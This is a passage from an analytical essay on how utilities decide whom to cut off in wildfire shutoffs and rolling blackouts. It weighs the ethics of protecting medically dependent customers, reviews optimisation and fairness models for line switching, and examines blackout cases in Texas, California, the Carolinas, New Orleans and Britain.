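A better argument is that identified people often face more concentrated risks. Suppose a shutoff would give each of ten oxygen users a 1% chance of dying, while leaving the power on would give each of 20,000 residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a fire. On average, the shutoff would cause 0.1 deaths and leaving the power on would cause 0.2, so adding up the risks favours the shutoff. But each oxygen user would bear a thousand times as much risk as any resident, so a rule that compares individuals one at a time,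 as Scanlon's does, could favour leaving the power on.

Over 1,000 such choices, a utility that always left the power on would see about 200 people die in fires, compared with about 100 deaths if it always shut the power off. The fire victims would be particular people too, which seems a strong reason to count expected deaths equally, whether or not anyone can identify the victims in advance. Giving identified people extra weight would also favour those who managed to register.

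Still, having a customer's address gives the utility a reason to act. It can bring an oxygen user a battery before the power goes off, which it can't do for an unknown future fire victim. If it knows who is in danger and does nothing to help, it can hardly defend the shutoff by saying the total harm was lower.

### What disabled people object to

Disabled people have good reason to distrust scores that decide who gets life-saving equipment. An Alabama emergency plan suggested that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators, and the state dropped it in 2020 after a federal complaint. New York's 2015 guidelines allowed hospitals, in a severe shortage, to reassign a long-term user's personal ventilator if the user came in for treatment. Disability advocates objected that this would make these users afraid to go to hospital, where many of them might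 need to go in a long power cut.

A shutoff model that gives dependent customers more weight can still be open to this criticism, depending on how it measures harm. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Suppose a ventilator user and a neighbour each have 20 years to live, and the scale scores the ventilator user's years at 0.5. The ventilator user's death then counts as a loss of 10 years and the neighbour's as a loss of 20. The model might give the ventilator user priority because of the danger, then halve that priority because of the disability. Utilities can avoid this by counting every death equally, regardless of age or health.

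Another objection is that a score can make it seem acceptable to leave people without help. When Britain was considering three-hour blackouts, Disability Equality Scotland's *Weekly Poll* (2022) asked the organisation's members whether they were concerned. Seventy-six said yes and 16 said no. One respondent said that homes with vital medical equipment should be "excluded from the blackout just as a hospital" would be. Others wanted generators delivered beforehand and instructions in formats they could use, and some thought they could manage for three hours.

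This was a small poll of people who chose to answer, so it can't show what disabled people in general think. But the replies describe needs that a single weight would miss, such as power for an electric hoist, heating for someone in pain from the cold, or light for someone on crutches who can't also hold a torch. Utilities should ask disabled customers what they would need in a cut before deciding how much weight to give them.

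### Whom the public would spare

Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked 389 people in Britain to choose between two health programmes. One would cure 100 people of a fatal illness, and the other would cure a larger number of people of either a nail disease or paraplegia. 71% said that no number of nail disease cures could take priority over the 100 lives, and 13% said the same about paraplegia cures.

Most people therefore rejected the idea that enough minor harms can outweigh a death, which an ordinary weighted sum implies, but they didn't agree on an alternative. Only 12% gave answers consistent with adding up all harms without limit. A third gave answers consistent with limited aggregation, 12% with leximin, and 44% with none of the principles the researchers considered. The survey was also about cures that were certain to work, not small risks from losing power, so it only indirectly supports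 ignoring minor losses in a blackout.

Surveys about electricity haven't covered home medical equipment so directly. *Public Perception of Power Restoration Priorities* (Murray-Tuite, 2024) analysed how about 1,700 people in the United States ranked six rules for restoring power and transport after a disaster. About 43% put essential services first, and 48% put "those who pay the most" last. People with a whole-house battery had 58% lower odds of putting essential services first, perhaps because an outage would affect them less. *Resident recovery priorities for activities and services after a hypothetical hurricane* (Shen, Murray-Tuite and colleagues) surveyed four large US cities and found broad support for restoring health and food services early.

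Texans seem to prefer short outages if there have to be any. In a University of Houston survey (2021), their favourite option after uninterrupted power was rolling blackouts of up to two hours. That would suit most households but be too long for someone with a 90-minute battery. A utility could put the two-circuit choice to its own customers, tell them how long the batteries last, and publish the answers of medically dependent customers separately so that the majority's answers don't obscure theirs.

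## Choosing which lines to switch off with an optimisation model

PG&E's risk-benefit tool judges one circuit at a time, but power lines form a network. A town with two supply lines may keep its power if one is switched off but lose it if both are. Researchers therefore use a computer to search the whole network for the combination of lines to switch off that keeps fire risk within a limit while cutting off as little demand as possible. Which customers such a model protects depends on what it minimises, and many published models minimise lost electricity.

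### The basic problem

Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data*, give a clear version of the problem. Each line *l* has a switch *zₗ*, which is 1 if the line is on and 0 if it is off. It also has a capacity *Fₗ* and a fire risk *rₗ* if it stays on. Each place *n*, usually a substation, wants an amount of power *dₙ* and goes without an amount *sₙ*. The model sets the switches to

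*minimise Σ sₙ*

under these conditions, where *fₗ* is the power flowing along a line and *R* is the limit on fire risk:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Σ rₗzₗ ≤ R* | The lines left on stay within the limit on total fire risk |
| *0 ≤ sₙ ≤ dₙ* | No place loses more power than it wanted |
| *−Fₗzₗ ≤ fₗ ≤ Fₗzₗ* | A line carries no more than its capacity, and nothing when it is off |
| Power in = power out | At each place, what arrives or is generated equals what people use or what flows onward |

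Power divides among the live lines according to their electrical properties, so operators can't choose the path it takes. The model approximates this division.

Suppose a power station supplies town A, which needs 30 MW, and town B, which needs 20 MW. Line 1 runs from the station to A and has a fire risk of 5. Line 2 runs from the station to B, has a risk of 4 and can carry only 35 MW. Line 3 joins the towns and has a risk of 2. Lines 1 and 3 have capacity to spare.

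| Lines left on | Total fire risk | Demand lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 15 MW |
| 1 only | 5 | 20 MW |
| 2 only | 4 | 30 MW |

If the limit is 6, the best choice is to switch off line 1 and send everything through B, at a loss of 15 MW. But the objective doesn't determine how that loss is split between A and B. The score is 15 whether A loses half its power and B loses none, or B keeps only 5 MW and A loses none.

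Three lines can be switched on or off in eight combinations. A network with 120 lines has more than a trillion trillion trillion, so researchers use solvers that can rule out large groups of combinations without testing each one.

Piansky and colleagues tried the method on a synthetic grid of about 9,000 substations and other connection points, with lines that follow California's real routes. They compared it with a threshold rule that switched off every line above a certain risk. For the same total fire risk, optimisation left about 80% less demand unserved. It switched off more low-risk lines so that a few high-risk lines that supplied many customers could stay on.

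A real utility shouldn't expect to save that much, because the threshold rule in the test switched off 10 to 100 times as many lines as past shutoffs did, which left a lot of room for improvement. Piansky and colleagues also acknowledge that a limit on total risk can leave the risk concentrated in one place. The best plan might keep a dangerous line live beside a village so that power can reach a distant city.

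The total also depends on how the modeller scores a line that crosses many squares of a fire-danger map. In one example, three lines each pass through a square with a danger of 100, so they tie if lines are scored by their highest value. The second line is the riskiest by average (67, against 50 and 60), and the third is the riskiest by sum (420, against 150 and 330). The different scores led to clearly different shutoffs on the California grid. All of these scores assume that every line is equally likely to fail.

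### Why counting electricity favours large users

A home oxygen concentrator draws roughly 300 watts and a central air conditioner perhaps 3,000. A model that minimises unserved demand therefore treats losing the air conditioner as ten times worse. It also gives a cold store that draws 500 kilowatts the same weight as 500 homes that draw one kilowatt each.

Distance can add to this bias. Long lines lose some of the power they carry, so cutting off a remote customer can save slightly more power than cutting off one near a power station. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, warn that models designed to reduce these losses tend to cut remote places first.

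*Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids*, by Sofia Taylor and colleagues, shows how much the choice of objective matters. The paper divides a feeder into blocks, each of which switches as one unit. If block *i* has demand *Pᵢ* and a vulnerability score *vᵢ*, the three objectives are

*demand only: minimise Σ Pᵢ(1 − zᵢ)*

*vulnerability only: minimise Σ vᵢ(1 − zᵢ)*

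*both: minimise Σ Pᵢvᵢ(1 − zᵢ)*

The researchers ran each objective on a small test feeder under about 1,000 limits on fire risk, and ranked the blocks by how often they stayed on. Block 1, which contains the substation, always stayed on.

| Block | Demand (kW) | Vulnerability | Rank, demand only | Rank, vulnerability only | Rank, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 185 | 9 | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
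| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5th | 4th | 5th |
| 4 | 1,013 | 4 | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| 5 | 25 | 6 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| 6 | 200 | 3 | 2nd | 5th | 4th |

Block 2 is the most vulnerable but ranks fourth by demand alone. Multiplying demand by vulnerability moves it to second, behind a block with less than half its vulnerability but more than five times its demand. The vulnerability scores are random numbers, so the ranking tests only the arithmetic and does not describe a real community.

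Taylor and colleagues also tested the combined objective on a realistic feeder in the San Francisco Bay Area. It halved the fire risk and still served 99.6% of demand, but this result relies on microgrids, which are parts of the grid that can run on their own solar panels and batteries. The model also covers only a single moment, so it does not account for batteries that may run out within hours during a fire shutoff that can last for days.

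### Sharing out the cuts

*Sharing the Load*, by Kody, West and Molzahn, gives the model a memory. Each day it first solves the problem without considering fairness. It then solves it again, allowing up to 5% more fire risk than in the first plan, and minimises

*β × share of demand lost + (1 − β) × unfairness*

The model prioritises the total when β is close to 1 and fairness when β is close to 0. Unfairness depends on a running tally of the electricity each place has lost. The weight of each loss falls by 10% a day, so a cut from eight days ago counts about half as much as yesterday's.

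The researchers simulated ten days of high fire danger in June 2021 on a test network of 73 substations, which they placed in southern California, Nevada and Arizona. Without the fairness term, 13.7% of demand went unserved. When they added the term, which penalises each new cut in proportion to what the place has already lost, with β at 0.75, the cuts fell more evenly. Unserved demand rose to 14.7%, and the share of fire risk removed dropped from 92.8% to 92.5%. These losses are small, but the test network has many generators and alternative routes, and a real one would probably offer fewer ways to move the cuts around.

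A different measure of unfairness, the gap between the places that had lost the most and the least, worked badly. With β at 0.25, unserved demand rose to 43.7%. Kody and colleagues suspect that the solver cut off places that could have kept their power, because that also narrows the gap. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection describes this fault.

Another weakness of the tally is that it counts megawatt-hours. A town that uses 5 megawatts and loses all of it for a day has lost 120 megawatt-hours, while a city that uses 500 megawatts and loses a tenth of it for three hours has lost 150. The next day, the model would treat the city as having suffered more.

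Fang and colleagues avoid this by measuring each place's loss as a share of its demand. They limit a version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Their version is 0 when every place loses the same share and 1 when a single place bears the whole loss. Their model deals with a sudden shortage, not fire weather. It uses the full alternating-current equations, which track voltage and line losses.

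In their 14-bus test network (a bus is a connection point such as a substation), the largest generator failed, leaving 440 megawatts to meet a demand of 518. Without an effective fairness limit, the cuts fell on just three buses, and one of them lost nearly all its power. The strictest limit spread the cuts across the network, with only 1.03 megawatts of extra cuts and a 1.27% increase in total cost.

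But the model assumes that a substation can lose any fraction of its demand. If every substation had to lose 15%, operators would still have to open about one feeder in seven at each, and the fairness limit wouldn't help them choose which. *Emergency load shedding to enhance resiliency considering operator and customer equity* (Bataduvaarachchi, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) also works at the substation level, and proposes an alternative to the method of the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, after the winter storm of February 2021.

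### What a cap on each area's share does

Zhou, Zamzam and Bernstein (2024), in *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation*, use a cap instead of a penalty:

*hours that one block is off ≤ ψ × hours off for all blocks added together*

They tested it over eight hours on the same small feeder as Taylor and colleagues. Without the cap, blocks 2 and 3 had 12 of the 15 block-hours of outage. The researchers then set ψ to 35%.

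| Block | Demand (kW) | Vulnerability | Hours off without the cap | Hours off with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 185 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,013 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | 15 | 16 |

The cap adds only one block-hour of outage overall, but nobody benefits from the shorter outage in block 3, which has no demand. If the other blocks use their normal amount of power throughout, the electricity lost rises by about 28%. Their total outage hours, weighted by vulnerability, also rise, from 68 to 75. In this example, the cap worsens the outcome even though it makes the figures more equal. A utility that used such a cap should at least exclude blocks with no customers.

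Zhou and colleagues also tested a larger feeder with 57 blocks over 24 hours. Without fairness rules, two blocks were off for the whole day and a third for 23 hours. Adding fairness rules, including a limit of six hours per block, barely changed the total outage time, which went from 120 block-hours to 118. The limit greatly helps someone with an eight-hour battery, because no block stays off long enough to drain it.

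The fairness rules might be worse for someone with a two-hour battery. In the paper's schedules, 22 blocks had a cut of more than two hours in a row with the rules, compared with only three without them.

### Using area scores to decide who comes first

The vulnerability scores in these models usually come from the Social Vulnerability Index of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It ranks census tracts on 16 factors covering poverty, household composition, disability, minority status, housing and transport.

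In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues tested whether such scores direct help to the people who lose the most power. Their model chooses which lines to bury and which to shut off on a synthetic grid resembling the Texas grid. In a simulated five-day shutoff with no buried lines, the average resident lost 1.22% of their electricity and Indigenous residents lost 2.52%.

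The researchers then gave the model $1 billion to bury lines. Some versions followed the Biden administration's Justice40 policy and reserved 40% of the benefit for tracts that a federal index marks as disadvantaged. Others used "min-max" fairness, which minimises the loss of whichever group is hit hardest:

*minimise α, where α ≥ demand lost by a group ÷ that group's total demand, for every group*

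| Rule | Demand lost, everyone | Demand lost, Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| Minimise the total, with 40% of the benefit reserved | 0.35–0.45% | 0.88–1.41% |
| Min-max, with or without the reserved share | 0.41–0.53% | 0.75–0.79% |

Reserving a share of the benefit made Indigenous residents worse off in three of the four versions. They make up less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where they are most numerous, so a score for the whole tract is a poor measure of how they fare. Pollack and colleagues call this the "curse of aggregation". Min-max works better because it counts Indigenous residents' own losses wherever they live.

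Min-max raised the overall loss by between 25% and 60%. It can also cause unnecessary power cuts, because a loss in a place where none of the worst-hit group lives doesn't affect the score. The researchers therefore had to add a second step that restored as much power as the lines left on could carry. They also warn that some states may forbid a public body from using race in this way.

Medically dependent customers are a small minority almost everywhere, so an area score probably hides them for the same reason. A utility could make them one of the groups in a min-max rule, which would raise fewer legal problems than grouping customers by race. But the group's average can look good even when one member's ventilator is without power for two days.

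Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, apply the same index to the harm of a fire instead of the harm of an outage. Their model limits the total of

*chance of ignition × vulnerability × fire damage*

over all the lines left on. Suppose two lines have the same chance of starting the same size of fire, but one crosses tracts with a score of 0.9 and the other crosses tracts with a score of 0.3. The first uses up three times as much of the limit, so the model has more reason to switch it off. That makes the people near it safer from fire, but more likely to lose power if the line also supplies them. In Taylor and colleagues' model, a high score helps people keep their power.

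Both uses are defensible because poor communities can find it harder to recover from either a fire or an outage. A utility that applies the index to only one harm should explain why. It should also check whom each line supplies, because a long transmission line may cross a tract without serving anyone there.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Some newer models use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out many actions in a simulator and gradually adopts those that earn a higher reward. Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, trained such a controller on test networks with 54 and 138 buses. Its actions are switch settings, and its reward is essentially

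*−(cost of energy + cost of switching + C × demand not served)*

Fire risk may depend on how heavily a line is loaded, and may jump once the load passes a threshold. Conventional solvers need simple formulas and often assume that risk rises in a straight line with load. The learned controller can handle a relationship of any shape because it only needs a simulator. In an extreme fire scenario, it cut off some customers to keep dangerous amounts of power off the lines, and had fewer line failures and lower costs than the conventional methods.

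Raut and colleagues note in their introduction that shutoffs harm medically vulnerable people, but *C* is the same at every bus. A kilowatt cut from a ventilator therefore lowers the reward as much as a kilowatt cut from a swimming pool pump.

Letting *C* vary from place to place would be easy, but checking what the controller then did would be harder. A conventional solver can prove how close a plan is to the best possible score, and Kody and colleagues' solver worked to within 1% of it. A trained controller normally comes with no such proof. It might also handle a rare case badly, such as a circuit with many ventilator users in the worst fire weather, if few of its training runs included one.

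*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (2026) plans switching over time and evaluates the plans by total wildfire-related cost. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) applies machine learning to transmission switching.

Recent work on repairing grids after disasters pays more attention to how long each place is without power, which is a better guide than kilowatts to whether someone's battery will last. In *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), the plan with the lowest total cost left one area dark for 17 hours, and a min-max plan reduced this to 10. No working line reached the area, so crews had to repair one sooner, and sharing out the available power differently couldn't have helped. Some versions that favoured vulnerable communities met the paper's fairness targets at a lower cost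 than treating all areas alike. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) tries to balance restoration times across a 69-bus network.

### How an average hides a ventilator user

None of the shutoff models by Kody, Taylor, Zhou, Pollack, Greenough and Raut and their colleagues uses a registry of medically dependent customers, and neither does Fang and colleagues' shortage model. Taylor and colleagues mention emPOWER and PG&E's medical baseline programme as possible sources, but chose the Social Vulnerability Index. They acknowledge that one ranking for a whole tract doesn't capture reliance on medical equipment.

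A census tract has about 4,000 people, so one more ventilator user changes the share with a disability by 0.025 percentage points, which is far too little to affect the tract's score. The table shows a possible consequence, using two made-up districts with 1,000 customers each. The utility has to cut off one of them.

| | Poorer district | Wealthier district | Which one loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
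| Ventilator users | 2 | 20 | |
| Vulnerability score | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Demand only (kW) | 1,000 | 2,500 | Poorer |
| Vulnerability only (score × customers) | 900 | 100 | Wealthier |
| Both (score × kW) | 900 | 250 | Wealthier |

Both objectives that use the index cut off the district with ten times as many ventilator users. The demand-only objective keeps that district's power on, but only because wealthier homes use more electricity.

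Real districts will rarely differ this much. The index is still somewhat useful, because poor people are less able to pay for a hotel or a generator and are more likely to have lung disease. It gives some idea of how well a community can cope with an outage, but it can't locate the people who would die in one.

A model could count people directly. If block *i* has *nᵢ* customers, *mᵢ* of them on a registry with a weight of *w*, the objective becomes

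*minimise Σ (1 − zᵢ)(nᵢ + (w − 1)mᵢ)*

This removes the advantage of large users, but it still treats a one-hour cut as half as bad as a two-hour cut. Zhou and colleagues' model can already limit the number of hours a block is off within a given period, and this limit could be used to account for batteries. If the shortest-lived backup on a block lasts four hours, a limit of four hours in any twelve would stop a cut from outlasting it and leave time to recharge.

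In bad fire weather, there may be no plan that meets both this limit and the limit on fire risk. The solver then finds no solution, and the utility knows it must help that household before cutting the power. Like leximin, this rule needs battery details that registries lack, and it can't protect anyone who never registered.

### Signs of a badly set objective

A circuit that goes off in every plan may be the most dangerous line. The utility can check by forcing the circuit to stay on and solving the problem again. If the new plan has almost the same fire risk and cuts off few extra people, the objective led to that circuit being switched off every time without a good reason.

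Another warning sign is a large change in the results after a small change in a weight. Kody and colleagues' results became erratic when they gave fairness a high priority. Some jumps are unavoidable, because a line is either on or off. Taylor and colleagues got only 15 different plans from their 1,000 or so limits on fire risk, so a tiny change in the limit could either leave the plan unchanged or black out a whole block.

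Sharp cut-offs make this worse. *Optimal Load Shedding for Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (Rao, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) gives each load an importance score and at first cuts only those that score below 0.8. In one test, this spared a load scoring 0.915, but the cut moved to one scoring 0.794 and grew from 54 to 75.6 megawatts. A score 0.006 higher would have protected the second load too. The scores were random placeholders. Rao and colleagues say their method is more reliable than an incident manager's experience, but they didn't compare it with any manager's decisions. A utility should vary its weights by, say, 10% in each direction and have someone examine every circuit whose result changes.

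A model can also protect the blocks that use the most electricity, even when its objective includes vulnerability. In Zhou and colleagues' main test on the small feeder, the model switched off the most vulnerable block for six of the eight hours, the longest the rules allowed, and the block with the highest demand for only one. The researchers explain that the model avoided cutting high-demand blocks. A simple check is to double one block's demand, as if a data centre had opened there, without changing the number of residents. If the block becomes less likely to lose power, the model is protecting electricity use.

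## Running rolling blackouts when supply falls short

Forecasters can usually predict dangerous winds days ahead, so utilities have time to run an optimisation model and question its results. When supply falls short, operators may have less than half an hour to act. Utilities therefore largely decide in advance who will lose power, by listing the circuits they are willing to cut. During the emergency, operators work down that list.

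### From the order to the circuit

Before cutting anyone off, a grid operator buys what power it can from neighbouring grids, calls on businesses that have agreed to use less in emergencies, and asks the public to save electricity. North American operators declare up to three levels of energy emergency as spare supply shrinks. At the third level, cuts are imminent or have already begun.

In Australia, the national market operator decides how much demand to cut, and the local distributor decides where to cut it. The distributor usually gets the instruction at very short notice, according to *Load shedding*, a customer guide from Powercor, which serves western Victoria. Duke Energy, which has over 2.7 million customers in North and South Carolina, does both jobs itself. Its control centres balance supply and demand and order the cuts.

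Duke's rolling blackouts of 24 December 2022 show how long each step can take. Severe cold had raised demand and stopped several power stations. The times below are for Duke Energy Carolinas, one of Duke's two companies in the region, and come from the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023).

| Time (a.m.) | Step |
|---|---|
| 4:00–6:30 | Load reduction programmes save about 723 MW across both companies |
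| 4:43 | Duke asks the public to save power |
| 5:18 | Neighbouring utilities learn on a conference call that no emergency power is available |
| 6:14 | The control centre orders a cut of 400 MW |
| 6:27 | Software carries out the cut |
| 7:00–7:01 | Software cuts another 600 MW |
| 7:25 | Duke's website announces rolling blackouts |
| About 10:00 | The order to cut power ends, though some customers stay off into the afternoon |

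The first power cut came 13 minutes after the order, compared with 25 minutes at the sister company, Duke Energy Progress. The announcement came about an hour after the first customers lost power.

Operators can't use that time to look into individual cases. Powercor warns that if a distributor acts too slowly, power may be cut on the high-voltage transmission network instead, which affects more people for longer. Duke Energy Progress had to cut about 111 MW that way at 7:52.

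### Who keeps power

Exemption lists mostly protect services. Lincoln's utility, for example, gives top priority to facilities that support "fundamental public services" and where losing power for more than two hours could have serious consequences, according to the American Public Power Association. An oxygen user without a cylinder could easily meet the two-hour test, but a private house doesn't provide a public service. According to the list, state law already requires nursing homes to have generators, so a nursing home with a generator can have priority over a house without one.

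Austin Utilities in Minnesota tells its customers that people who share a feeder with medical or emergency services may also keep their power. PG&E prints each customer's rotating outage block on the bill, and block 50 is exempt. Many households are in block 50 because of what else is on their circuit.

Rules and guidance in four places treat medically dependent homes in much the same way:

| | Who has protection | Medically dependent homes |
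|---|---|---|
| California | Hospitals, police, fire stations and other essential services | Medical baseline enrolment gives no exemption from rolling blackouts |
| Texas | Critical loads such as hospitals and, since 2021, key gas facilities | State rules say critical care status doesn't guarantee power and tell customers to arrange backup |
| Britain | Essential sites under the Electricity Supply Emergency Code, if the network can supply them separately | The Priority Services Register gives no exemption from planned three-hour cuts |
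| Australia (Powercor) | Areas with major hospitals, water and sewage pumping, or major public transport | "It is unlikely we could selectively keep power on to individual customers" |

Powercor attributes this to the design of its network, though some major hospitals have their own feeder. It also says the first areas to lose power will be mainly residential. Australia's notice rule for life support customers doesn't help in a supply emergency because it covers only planned cuts.

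There is a reasonable case for putting hospitals first even though they have generators, because a hospital treats hundreds of people at once and is where oxygen users will go when their cylinders run out. But this doesn't justify protecting the shops and houses that share its feeder. A utility could protect fewer of them by adding switches that let it cut power to the rest of the feeder while keeping the hospital on.

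### What rotation can and cannot cover

The amount of time each circuit spends without power depends on two shares:

*share of time off = share of demand to be cut ÷ share of demand on circuits that can take turns*

| Demand to be cut | Hours off per day if half of demand can rotate | If a quarter can rotate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 26% | 12.5 | Not enough circuits |

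California's blackouts of August 2020 were near the top of this table. During a heat wave, the state's grid operator ordered a cut of about 1,000 MW on 14 August, roughly 2% of demand, and a smaller one the next day. About 490,000 customers lost power on the first day, for between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. In their official root cause analysis, the grid operator and two state agencies attributed the blackouts to the extreme heat, planning that had not secured enough supply for the early evening, and flaws in the day-ahead electricity market. Rotation worked in that the shortage was small and the cuts ended the same evening, but the longest cuts would have outlasted a 90-minute battery.

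Texas in February 2021 was at the bottom of the table. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering cuts soon after 1 a.m. on 15 February, as cold shut down power stations and gas supplies. Frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, barely above the 59.3 at which the first automatic relays would have acted. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, power stations could have started disconnecting to avoid damage. ERCOT eventually ordered 20,000 MW of cuts, about 26% of the peak demand it expected without them.

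Texas required utilities to keep automatic relays on circuits carrying a quarter of their load. Those circuits can overlap with protected ones, but if a utility had, for example, half its load on protected circuits and no overlap, only a quarter would be left for rotation. That is slightly less than the share it had to cut, so it could not rotate the outages. The remaining quarter would all stay off, and the utility would have to start cutting circuits it meant to keep on.

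The city utility in Austin, Texas, had software to rotate the cuts. But the grid operator, ERCOT, kept ordering more, at times every 30 minutes, and the software soon ran out of circuits on its list. Staff then manually switched off some circuits that had automatic relays. This met the orders but weakened the grid's last defence, because a relay can't drop a circuit that is already off. Staff could not easily switch off the network that feeds downtown, so they asked businesses there to use less power, and many did. Thomas Pierpoint, the utility's former head of engineering, told the American Public Power Association that the utility had staffed for the worst it expected, but the event was worse.

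The list of protected sites also omitted important ones. A federal review of the storm found that utilities had cut power to gas wells and processing plants not registered as critical, which reduced the fuel reaching power stations and deepened the shortage. Texas has since required gas companies to identify such sites. That was sensible, but each site added to the list can take another circuit out of the rotation.

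In *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), Carvallo and colleagues used satellite images of lights at night to see which areas went dark. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas. The images can't show why an area went dark, such as whether it was on an unprotected circuit or had a broken line, so the result doesn't show that anyone chose circuits by race. But a utility that protects downtown offices and hospital districts is also, in effect, choosing which residents are left exposed to blackouts, and it should check who they are before the next emergency. A freeze also endangers people who don't use medical equipment, since most of the deaths that Texas counted were from cold.

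### When the rotation tool failed at Duke

Duke's software was meant to cut a circuit for 15 to 30 minutes, restore it and move on to the next one. A person with an hour of battery power would have been safe on that schedule. Instead, about 95,000 customers in South Carolina lost power for an average of just under three hours, and some for more than ten.

Scott Batson, then Duke's chief distribution officer, admitted that the tool "did not respond" to commands and that operators had to take over by hand, according to WRAL's *Duke Energy apologizes to customers*. By 6:45 a.m., the cuts had taken 234 circuits offline. INDY Week reported that Batson also said Duke had used the tool since 2017 and had tested it on 12 December, less than two weeks before the storm.

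The Office of Regulatory Staff's review explains why that test was falsely reassuring. Duke had tested the tool only in simulation, because a test on the live grid would have cut off real customers. The simulated cuts were also smaller than those Duke needed on 24 December. In addition, a software update had caused problems between the tool and Duke's other programs.

The two companies' copies of the tool failed at different points. At Duke Energy Progress, the tool stopped responding at 6:57, seven minutes after the first cut, during an attempt to restore power. At Duke Energy Carolinas, it cut 1,000 MW but failed at 7:54, when operators asked for 300 MW more. The company never made that extra cut, but its staff had to restore customers by hand. At both companies, the software could cut power but could not rotate the outages, so the grid was safe but the customers who lost power first were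 stuck without it. Utilities testing such a tool should therefore test restoration at full scale, with every connected program running.

Duke also told customers that the power would be back in 30 to 60 minutes, because the tool should have restored it in that time. Someone with a two-hour battery might reasonably have stayed at home because of that message.

The review's explanation of the fault relies largely on Duke's answers. The company withheld its draft analysis of the causes as privileged, so the regulator's staff could not use it. The failure is well established, since Duke did not deny it despite having good reason to, but the account of the software update is a little less certain. Duke has since installed a fix, which it has again tested in simulation.

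Manual rotation doesn't always go this badly. Lincoln's utility kept each outage to one hour in February 2021 with a mostly manual process, but it serves a single city. Duke's operators had to take over hundreds of circuits without warning, after the software had already disconnected them.

Some of Duke's own customers lost power to cover a shortfall that belonged to other utilities. Shortly after 5 a.m., a 501 MW power station that supplied several municipal utilities broke down. Duke kept those utilities' customers on, and told the reviewers that it had no practical way to cut them in time. The station's output was equal to about a quarter of the roughly 1,960 MW that the two Duke companies cut. A medically dependent household could not have predicted from any list that it might lose power for this reason.

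### A local shortage in New Orleans and automatic cuts in Britain

On 25 May 2025, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid from Manitoba to Louisiana, ordered power cuts of about 600 MW in south-east Louisiana. Around 100,000 customers in and around New Orleans lost power that evening with almost no warning. The wider region had electricity to spare, but nearby power stations and a transmission line were out of service, and the remaining lines could not safely bring in enough.

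A shortage of this kind can't be shared across a region, because cutting power in Minnesota doesn't relieve an overloaded line in Louisiana. The utilities could rotate outages only among circuits inside the affected area, which makes the shares in the formula above much less favourable. Someone in New Orleans with an oxygen concentrator needed to know about a local weakness that few people outside the control rooms were watching, and a statewide figure for spare capacity would not have shown it.

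In Britain on 9 August 2019, a large offshore wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators lost output almost together after a lightning strike. Frequency fell from 50 hertz to 48.8, and relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers without anyone choosing the circuits that day. The network companies restored their power within about 45 minutes.

The relays cut off Newcastle Airport, which showed that engineers had installed them on circuits that supplied essential sites. Ipswich Hospital also lost power, but its own protective equipment caused the outage. Trains caused the longest disruption. Some trains of a newer type shut down when the frequency dropped, although the relays had not cut their supply, and some of these could not restart until a technician arrived.

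Utilities can't help medically dependent customers during an event this sudden. But whenever a new hospital or clinic opens, they can review which circuits have relays, and they could also count the registered life-support users on those circuits. Moving a relay from a circuit with ten ventilator users to a similar one with none would cost little, and utilities would have months to do it correctly.

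### Switching single homes with smart meters

During a supply shortage, the power line in the street can stay live, so a utility could use smart meters to keep one house on while its neighbours take turns losing power.

Poudel, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Orchestrating Distributed Assets to Expand Resilience During Rolling Outages*, simulated the idea on a rural feeder in north Texas during the 2021 storm. In each period, a program decides whether home *i* is on (*xᵢ* = 1) or off (*xᵢ* = 0). It sets the switches to

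*maximise Σ αᵢxᵢ*

under these conditions, where *Pᵢ* is the most power that a home may draw:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Σ Pᵢxᵢ ≤ power available* | The homes left on can't use more than the grid, solar panels and batteries supply |
| *xᵢ = 1 for homes on a mandatory list* | Some customers never lose power |

The number *αᵢ* measures how long a home has waited for power. After each period, the program multiplies *αᵢ* by a fixed factor if the home had no power and divides it by the same factor if the home had power. If the factor is 2, a home that has been without power for three periods counts eight times as much as it did at the start, so it soon gets power.

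The researchers limited the feeder to 620 kilowatts for 48 hours. They compared having the utility share customers' batteries and generators across the feeder with letting each owner keep their own.

| Average indoor temperature | Shared | Kept by owners |
|---|---|---|
| All homes | 53.8°F | 50.7°F |
| Homes with a battery or generation | 54.0°F | 52.0°F |
| Homes with neither | 53.3°F | 48.8°F |

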